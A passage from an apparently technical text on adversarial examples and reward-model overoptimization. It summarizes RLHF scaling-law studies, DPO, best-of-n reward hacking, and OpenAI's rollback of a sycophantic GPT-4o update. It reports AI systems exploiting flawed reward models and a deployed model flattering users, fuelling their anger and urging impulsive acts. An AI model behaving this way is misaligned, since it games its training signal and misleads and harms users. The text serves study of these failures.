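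Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the function is exactly linear within each region of input space and bends at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a real image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the function is less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. These findings rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which the attack never leaves one piece. The paper goes further and concludes that they falsify the explanation's basic assumption, but the calculation above depends only on a steady rise. A function can bend many times and still rise steadily, and Goodfellow and colleagues' plots show class scores that change in long straight stretches as ε increases.

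Goodfellow and colleagues also tried starting from random noise instead of a photograph, which is closer to searching for the input that a model scores highest. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. To get a particular class from a CIFAR-10 network, they took one gradient step from random noise towards that class. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. A few attempts were therefore enough to produce noise that the network labelled as any class they chose. They could train a digit network to reject random noise without error, but noise plus one gradient step still fooled it.

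### Memorized label noise as a cause

Hao and Zhang proved that fitting wrong labels increases a linear model's adversarial risk, and it might do the same in a neural network. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues looked for this effect in theory and in experiments in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020).

Their theorem covers any classifier that fits all its training labels. It assumes that small balls of radius ρ cover the data and that each ball contains only one true class. With enough training examples, every ball will contain a mislabelled one. As in Peng and Yang's argument, an attacker can then move any new input onto a mislabelled example, here by changing it by at most 2ρ. For 100 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, the theorem's formula shows that about 92,000 training examples are enough to make every new input vulnerable with 99% probability.

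In their first experiment, they made 4,000 training images by adding independent normal noise to the pixels of one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped a share η of the labels, trained a four-layer network, and attacked it with PGD, allowing changes of up to 64/255 per pixel. When the added noise had a small variance, all images of a digit were nearly identical, so the network could not memorize the wrong labels, and its test error and error under attack both stayed low. When the variance was 1, the network fitted every label, and for a range of η its test error stayed very close to zero while its error under attack jumped.

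The theorem probably does not explain this jump directly. With a variance of 1, two training images of the same digit typically differ by more than 4 in at least one of their 784 pixels, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.25 cannot reach a mislabelled image. The attack on the linear model, which picks up a little stored noise from each of many examples, is a more likely mechanism. Sanyal and colleagues found that most adversarial images lie close to mislabelled examples of the opposite class, but they measured distance in the network's last hidden layer, not in pixels.

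They repeated the test on the full MNIST data with a convolutional network, the standard design for images. They gave random labels to varying shares of the training set. As the share rose, error under attack rose sharply, while test error rose much more slowly.

In the two-image problem, the network had learned the correct labels by the 20th iteration but not yet the wrong ones. It had far fewer adversarial inputs at that point than at the 160th iteration, after it had memorized all the labels. This may partly explain why early stopping makes networks more robust.

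Adversarial training also reduces memorization. In another MNIST experiment, with random labels on 15% of the training data, ordinary training fitted every label. An adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels. This is good evidence that adversarial training avoids fitting some wrong labels, but the network still fitted around 8,000 of the roughly 9,000 random labels (15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images).

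Memorized noise can't be the whole explanation. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s has too few weights to memorize many wrong labels, yet the attack still raised its error to 99%. As a second cause, Sanyal and colleagues propose that ordinary training favours decision boundaries too simple to keep a safe distance from the data. Their evidence is a network trained on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, whose outputs they then merged into broader classes. It was more robust than a network trained only on the broad classes.

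### Features that predict labels but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are fragile because they have learned something true about the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they call a function g(x) a useful feature if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y·g(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

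The feature is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed change to each input:

average of [minimum over δ of y·g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can help predict the label on ordinary inputs but mislead the classifier when an attacker alters the input slightly. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and an input has 10,000 features, each equal to 0.03y plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. Each feature is almost useless alone, but their average is 0.03y with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, the average becomes −0.03y and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The shift is only 6% of each feature's standard deviation. The attack works even though every label is correct and no other classifier using these features could predict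 better on unaltered inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, altered each training image slightly so that the network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels all look wrong, with a picture of a dog marked "cat", for example. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

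If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new one would have learned nothing useful about real photographs. The results show otherwise:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, class t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, class t fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

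The last row, which uses fixed classes, is the stricter test. With random classes, an alteration might leave a faint visible trace of t, and Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. With fixed classes, every dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned to recognize dogs by what people can see would give that wrong label to every real dog. The new network still labelled 43.7% of real photographs correctly, so it must have relied mainly on the invisible patterns.

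Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.9% under attack, compared with 95.3% and 0% for ordinary training on the original images. A network's vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on the training data, not just on the training method.

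Correcting every label does not protect a classifier that depends on patterns that really predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. This differs from the earlier linear model, where removing the label noise nearly restored the best possible search result. In a simplified setting with two normal distributions, Ilyas and colleagues show that even a classifier that has learned the distributions exactly is vulnerable, and that its vulnerability depends only on the shape of the data. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, because the attacker changes a feature that usually goes with the class without changing the class.

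### What it means that attacks transfer

An adversarial image made for one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues found that this happens even when the networks were trained on separate sets of images, and took this as evidence that overfitting to particular data was not the only cause. Networks trained on different images memorize different quirks, so if the same image fools both, the cause is probably something they share, such as patterns found in both training sets or similarities in their design and training.

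Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial images to fool a deep network and gave them to a simple linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the deep network was compared with a very different kind of model, which responds only near stored examples.

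Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared fragile features. To test this explanation, they trained five network designs on the apparently mislabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images. This pattern makes sense if some designs pick up the same fragile features as the ResNet-50 more readily than others.

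However, some adversarial inputs do not transfer. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately constructed a set of these and found that a network trained on them classified ordinary images poorly. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample and say their findings do not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial inputs that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are real features, since one would expect a network to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

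The two main accounts can both be true, and the remaining disagreement is about how much each contributes. Memorized label noise makes networks more vulnerable when there is a lot of it. But ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 fall to 0% accuracy under attack even when no one has added wrong labels, and attacks transfer between networks that share no training images. These results suggest that label noise contributes less than the other cause in standard image data.

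### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is adversarial training, the method that Chen and colleagues applied to linear classifiers:

minimize over θ: average over i of [maximum over δ within the limit of ℓ(f̂(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)]

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for a deep network, because an attack of seven gradient steps, the number Ilyas and colleagues used, requires seven extra gradient calculations for every weight update.

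Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical with their one-step attack. On MNIST, this training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In one comparison, it also slightly improved ordinary accuracy, lowering test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. On harder images, making a classifier robust usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified 95.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adversarial training against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.25 lowered this to 92.77%, and a limit of 1.0 lowered it to 81.62%.

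Bunzel (2026) measured this drawback in *VanillaBench* for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose entries ran to 2024. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table gives averages, and its last column compares robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, where Bunzel could find them.

| Data set and limit on the attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost |
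|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. It therefore fails on about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested other RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the stronger models, a Swin-B network, classified 79.1% correctly without an attack and 53.1% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255.

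Progress has been slow for such a simple problem. Carlini says that researchers have written about 9,000 papers on it and that the best CIFAR-10 results levelled off in the four years after AutoAttack appeared in 2020. Published defences have often failed as soon as someone else tested them. Carlini describes a defence presented at a leading security conference with attack code that raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 100% on a subset of the data. The attack was moving in the wrong direction, and changing one character to reverse it cut accuracy to 5%.

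Researchers also disagree about why robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network give up fragile features that help it classify those images. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to rare training examples, such as an unusual kind of cat. A robust network doesn't memorize these, much as it doesn't memorize wrong labels, so it fails on similar images in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues doubt that the loss is unavoidable, since people recognize images both accurately and robustly, and suspect that networks learn the wrong internal representation.

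Adversarial training needs a correct label for every input that the attack finds. For images, the trainer copies the label of the original photograph, assuming that a small change does not alter what the picture shows. That assumption fails for large changes, and most other searches have no equivalent label to copy. When a search produces a new alloy or a new answer, for example, nobody has measured how good it really is. Conservative training of design surrogates has to work without such labels.

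## A language model trained against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into a useful assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. No person has judged most of the answers produced during this training, so the language model can drift unnoticed toward answers that the reward model overrates.

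### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a person sees a prompt x and two answers, y₀ and y₁. Reward models usually assume that the person prefers y₀ with probability

P(y₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)])

where r is the score of an answer. Under this rule, called the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model r̂ to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

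The language model is the policy, π. Reinforcement learning samples answers from it, scores them with the frozen reward model, and changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Most versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so that the quantity to maximize is

r̂(x, y) − λ log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

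The average of the log term over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, and λ sets how much it costs.

### A large reward model in place of people

To see where overoptimization begins, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many stages of the search, which would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each frozen proxy and used the gold model to measure how much the answers had really improved.

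They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average. They tried best-of-n and PPO, and most PPO runs had no KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose one about a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as rating the pothole slightly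 above the sponge, so its scores count as the truth only within the experiment.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence from n. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n u^(n−1), which is also the density ratio between the search and the starting policy. The divergence is the average log of this ratio:

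KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the winner. The derivation does not account for ties or repeated answers, so in general the formula is only an upper bound.

The gold reward followed a different curve for each kind of search:

R_bon(d) = d (α_bon − β_bon d)

R_RL(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d)

Here α describes how fast the search produces gains, and β how fast those gains shrink. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and did not derive them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails there, but the alternatives they tried did worse.

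The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n this gives

α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/(2β) and R(d*) = α²/(4β)

and for reinforcement learning

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the distance where that gain peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at e ≈ 2.7 times its own peak distance. Beyond these points, the answers are worse than the starting policy's.

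The next table works this out for assumed coefficients, which are only meant to show how the formulas behave. They are not Gao and colleagues' values.

| Search | Assumed α | Assumed β | KL at peak (nats) | Gold reward at peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.08 | 25 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.5 | 403 |
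| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.15 | 403 | 3.0 | 2,981 |

In the first row, the gold reward peaks at n ≈ 1,400. At n = 60,000 it is still 0.93, so using more than forty times as many samples loses only 7% of the gain. Halving β doubles the peak reward, but reaching it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With a good enough proxy, best-of-n requires too many samples to be practical long before it becomes harmful. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because further training steps can keep moving the policy away from its starting point.

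Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. That prediction is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data they already had. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same result. The divergence grows only with log n for best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Some of this divergence affects neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, since a policy can change its wording in ways that both reward models ignore. KL is therefore useful for comparing two runs of the same method but not for comparing different methods. When Gao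 and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two rewards, then reached a higher peak gold reward.

### What size, data and a KL penalty changed

Larger proxies were more robust. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

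More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss (the loss on held-out comparisons) of log 2, or 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and going through the same 2,000 four times lowered it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

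Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger policy was no better at finding the proxy's mistakes. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization against the proxy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is more surprising, because the penalty is the usual protection against overoptimization. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL, but its gold score at that KL was no better. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so it affected the gold score much as stopping the training early would. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

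### Errors that slow the gain and errors that reverse it

Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret the two coefficients. Regressional error is the noise that a search selects along with real quality, and in the simple normal case it only slows the gain. Proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to this noise. For example, if the proxy score rose by 1.2 per unit of d and α were 0.8, a third of the apparent improvement would be regressional error.

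The fall in gold reward needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues expect that most of it comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that more length is always better, and optimization will then push answers past the length at which extra words help. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They interpret β as a measure of this extremal error, and its decline with proxy size as a sign that larger reward models extrapolate better. They did not measure the two kinds of error separately, so this remains an interpretation.

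Best-of-n can leave the training distribution even though every answer it considers comes from the starting policy. The proxy typically ranks the winner of 60,000 draws in about the top 1/60,000 of the policy's answers. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 answers, so only about three of those answers would rank that high for their prompts. The proxy therefore has almost no data on the answers that such a search selects.

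The other two categories, causal and adversarial error, matter less here. A causal error would look much like a regressional one. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length gives longer answers that are no more informative. Adversarial error would require a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that. They caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

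### Whether accuracy predicts the result of a search

Developers would like to know how robust a reward model is before they train a policy against it. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, even if one was a large model trained on little data and the other a small model trained on a lot. They compared validation loss with the gold score under best-of-1,000 sampling and found only weak evidence for their guess.

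Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested a similar idea with accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a reward model prefers the right answer. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with each of the other nine as its proxy, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they optimized a policy against the proxy and compared its gold reward with that of a policy optimized directly against the gold model.

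The proxies' accuracy helped predict the outcome. Its rank correlation with the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would be a perfect match. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to different policies. As best-of-n optimization increased, the gold reward barely declined with one gold model but declined for nearly every proxy with another, even though accuracies were similar.

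Wen and colleagues also calculated what to expect if regressional error were the only problem. With normally distributed rewards and noise, accuracy a fixes the fraction of the proxy's apparent gain that is real. They solved the equation numerically, but it also has an exact solution:

real fraction = sin²[π(a − ½)]

Optimizing against a reward model with 75% accuracy should produce half of the gain the model predicts, and with 60% accuracy only about a tenth. Some measured results were far from these estimates, which suggests that other kinds of error also affected them. Average accuracy, like average test error, cannot reveal a mistake confined to rare answers with very high scores.

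The best way to test a reward model also depended on the strength of the search. The most informative test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top answer with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further into the high-scoring range, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks good answers.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found the same gap between best-of-n and PPO. Reward models could score well on its benchmark and do well in best-of-n, yet give worse policies under PPO if they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on unfamiliar prompts. Even without either problem, a higher benchmark score brought little benefit under PPO. Six such reward models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

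*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with results after best-of-n sampling and at 0.37 with results after PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were at most 0.14. But the figures appear to come from a comparison of only six reward models, so chance could explain much of the difference.

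*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason for the weak link. Benchmarks usually contain answers from many different language models, but during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Wen and colleagues tried building test sets from the policy's own answers, but this did not consistently improve the prediction. However, they sampled those answers before optimization, and the policy's answers may be quite different afterward.

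Even the gold score can be misleading if it is an overall average. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained against a visual reward model, reports that overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common, so a curve of average success would have shown no overoptimization.

### How much search a given amount of data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. Someone compares M pairs of answers without knowing their rewards in advance. A policy then uses the results to choose an answer, while staying on average within K nats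 of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain over the base policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

One part of the minimum comes from the limit of K nats. Choosing the best of n normal values gains roughly σ√(2 log n) and uses about log n nats, so K nats allow a gain of about σ√(2K). The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they give no information about any other answer. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM candidates.

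Aouad and colleagues also describe a way to get close to this upper bound, which is to take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair. This uses M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. Random errors in the labels do not change the form of the result.

The bound implies steeply diminishing returns to more data. With p = 1, it is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The bound also implies that ten times as much data justifies searching about 2.3 nats of KL further, since log 10 ≈ 2.3.

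Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n. They fitted four curves to the results for the smallest proxy size. The table's first column gives the quantity that the gain should grow with. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

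| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The R² for √(log M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all proxy sizes, with clean or noisy labels and two optimization methods. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M. In the smallest proxies with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, while statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with clean labels. Each fit uses ten trained models.

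The experiment also differs from the theory. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Gold scores for individual prompts were somewhat skewed rather than normally distributed. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and did not train any policies.

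Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy score of an answer is its posterior mean, the expected true reward given all the comparisons. For any policy that chooses on the basis of those comparisons,

expected true reward = expected proxy reward

Raising the expected proxy score then raises the expected true reward by the same amount. A larger KL budget never lowers the true reward, which eventually plateaus. The posterior mean corrects the optimizer's curse because it has this same property.

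Yet in Aouad and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, gold reward could rise and then fall. For it to fall, the proxy must rank some answers above others that have a higher expected gold reward given the comparisons, an error that limited data alone does not produce. A neural network makes this error when it has learned to reward length and extends the pattern to answers far longer than any it has seen. Equal, independent normal noise in every score would not cause the error, because correcting for the noise leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Better use of the same comparisons could therefore prevent the fall, but it could not raise the plateau above the bound.

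### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, an obvious response is to have people judge those answers and train it again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in the rounds add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then gives

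R_RL(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d + β_RL log k)

The extra gain from using k rounds is βd log k. New comparisons reduce the loss that β describes but leave the regressional error in α unchanged. If u = d/k, the total gain is k × u(α − β log u), which is k times the gain from one round. With the assumed values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain from one round peaks at 1.5, and four rounds would reach 5.9. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when k is too large.

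Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and found smaller benefits. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model compared the answers in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it.

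After one round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. Later rounds prevented this collapse and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward. The best approach trained each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original weights every time. But gains levelled off after three rounds, and every approach still showed some overoptimization after four.

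Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst, although it fits Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add up. A policy that had overoptimized was hard to repair. The average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because the policy's answers had become much less varied. New labels correct the reward model's scores for bad answers, but the policy must still produce better answers before reinforcement learning can reward them.

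### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on the fact that the policy with the highest reward, after the KL penalty, has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/λ]

Solving for r shows that any policy has an implicit reward, λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], up to a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this reward into the usual loss for reward models. If h is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss for each pair is log(1 + e^(−h)). Training minimizes the average loss on a fixed dataset. It never samples an answer from the policy, and there is no frozen reward model to optimize against.

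Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall anyway in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with seven values of λ. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting point, this win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. These runs got worse before any example was repeated, so memorization of repeated examples is an unlikely cause.

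Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the hump but don't show which formula describes it best. For DPO and one of the other methods, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate. The third method showed a weak relation, which disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size.

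Their explanation is that the comparisons leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the starting policy gives equally often. One person prefers A to B, and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and C the other 98%, although nobody has judged C. In a toy experiment with a single comparison, all three training methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the data became less likely.

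DPO complicates the contrast between fitting and searching. Its objective makes it a form of fitting, but it produces a policy that people use to write answers, and the formula above makes that policy favour answers with a high implicit reward. DPO fits the reward and finds the policy that maximizes it (less the KL penalty) in the same step. The danger therefore arises even without a separate search stage, whenever the answers people get are concentrated where a learned function is high, including places where the data provide little information about it.

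The choice of loss also matters. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, so unlike the squared loss on a numerical label, it has no natural stopping point. IPO, a related method, uses (h − 1)², which penalizes a margin that is too wide. Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to overoptimization, and their largest model showed little or none with it. The remaining method, SLiC, uses max(0, 1 − h), which is zero once h reaches 1 and does not penalize a wider margin. It behaved much like DPO. This suggests that penalizing too wide a margin helps, although the smaller models still overoptimized with IPO.

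### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Researchers in a laboratory can detect overoptimization when the gold score falls, but a company whose assistant is in public use has no gold score and may learn of the problem from its users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that too much RLHF can make a model verbose, rigid or sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) even when no measurement shows a problem.

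On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 28 April, OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

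Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is a Goodhart failure, but it is not clearly the one that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiment, the proxy was an imperfect copy of the gold model that supplied its labels. If users reward flattery in the moment and regret it later, optimizing against even a perfect model of their immediate reactions would favor responses they later regret. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch between labels and people's real intentions as another source of overoptimization, one that their setup leaves out. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it. OpenAI said it would change its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy and add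 further safeguards for honesty.

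## Picking the best of many samples by a learned score

Best-of-n is the mildest search method in common use. It computes no gradients, it leaves the language model that writes the n answers unchanged, and every candidate is an answer that model could have given anyway. Even so, a large n can make the chosen answers worse.

To see why, let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at proxy rank u, where u is again the share of the generator's answers that score lower. Since the winner's rank has density n u^(n−1), the expected true reward is

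F(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n u^(n−1) du

The winner's rank averages n/(n+1), which is 0.9 for n = 9 and 0.999 for n = 999, so F(n) depends increasingly on the few highest-scoring answers as n grows. An answer can score this high because it is good or because the model overrates it. In the earlier case of a model that wrongly ranks one input in 1,000 above all others, best-of-10 returns such an input 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 63%.

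### When more samples stop helping

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which the proxy score equals u and the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. The true reward peaks at u ≈ 0.92 and falls to 0 at the top score, u = 1. F(n), the average true reward of the highest-scoring of n answers, is then proportional to n/[(n+12)(n+13)]. It rises from 0.19 for a single random answer to 0.68 at n = 12, then falls to 0.27 at n = 100. At n = 156 it is back to 0.19, no better than picking an answer at random.

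Integrating by parts gives the slope of F:

F′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) (−ln u) uⁿ du

The factor (−ln u) uⁿ is never negative, and its weight shifts towards u = 1 as n grows. More samples help as long as true reward rises with proxy rank over the range where most of that weight lies. Once n is large, whether more samples help depends only on the slope of r near u = 1.

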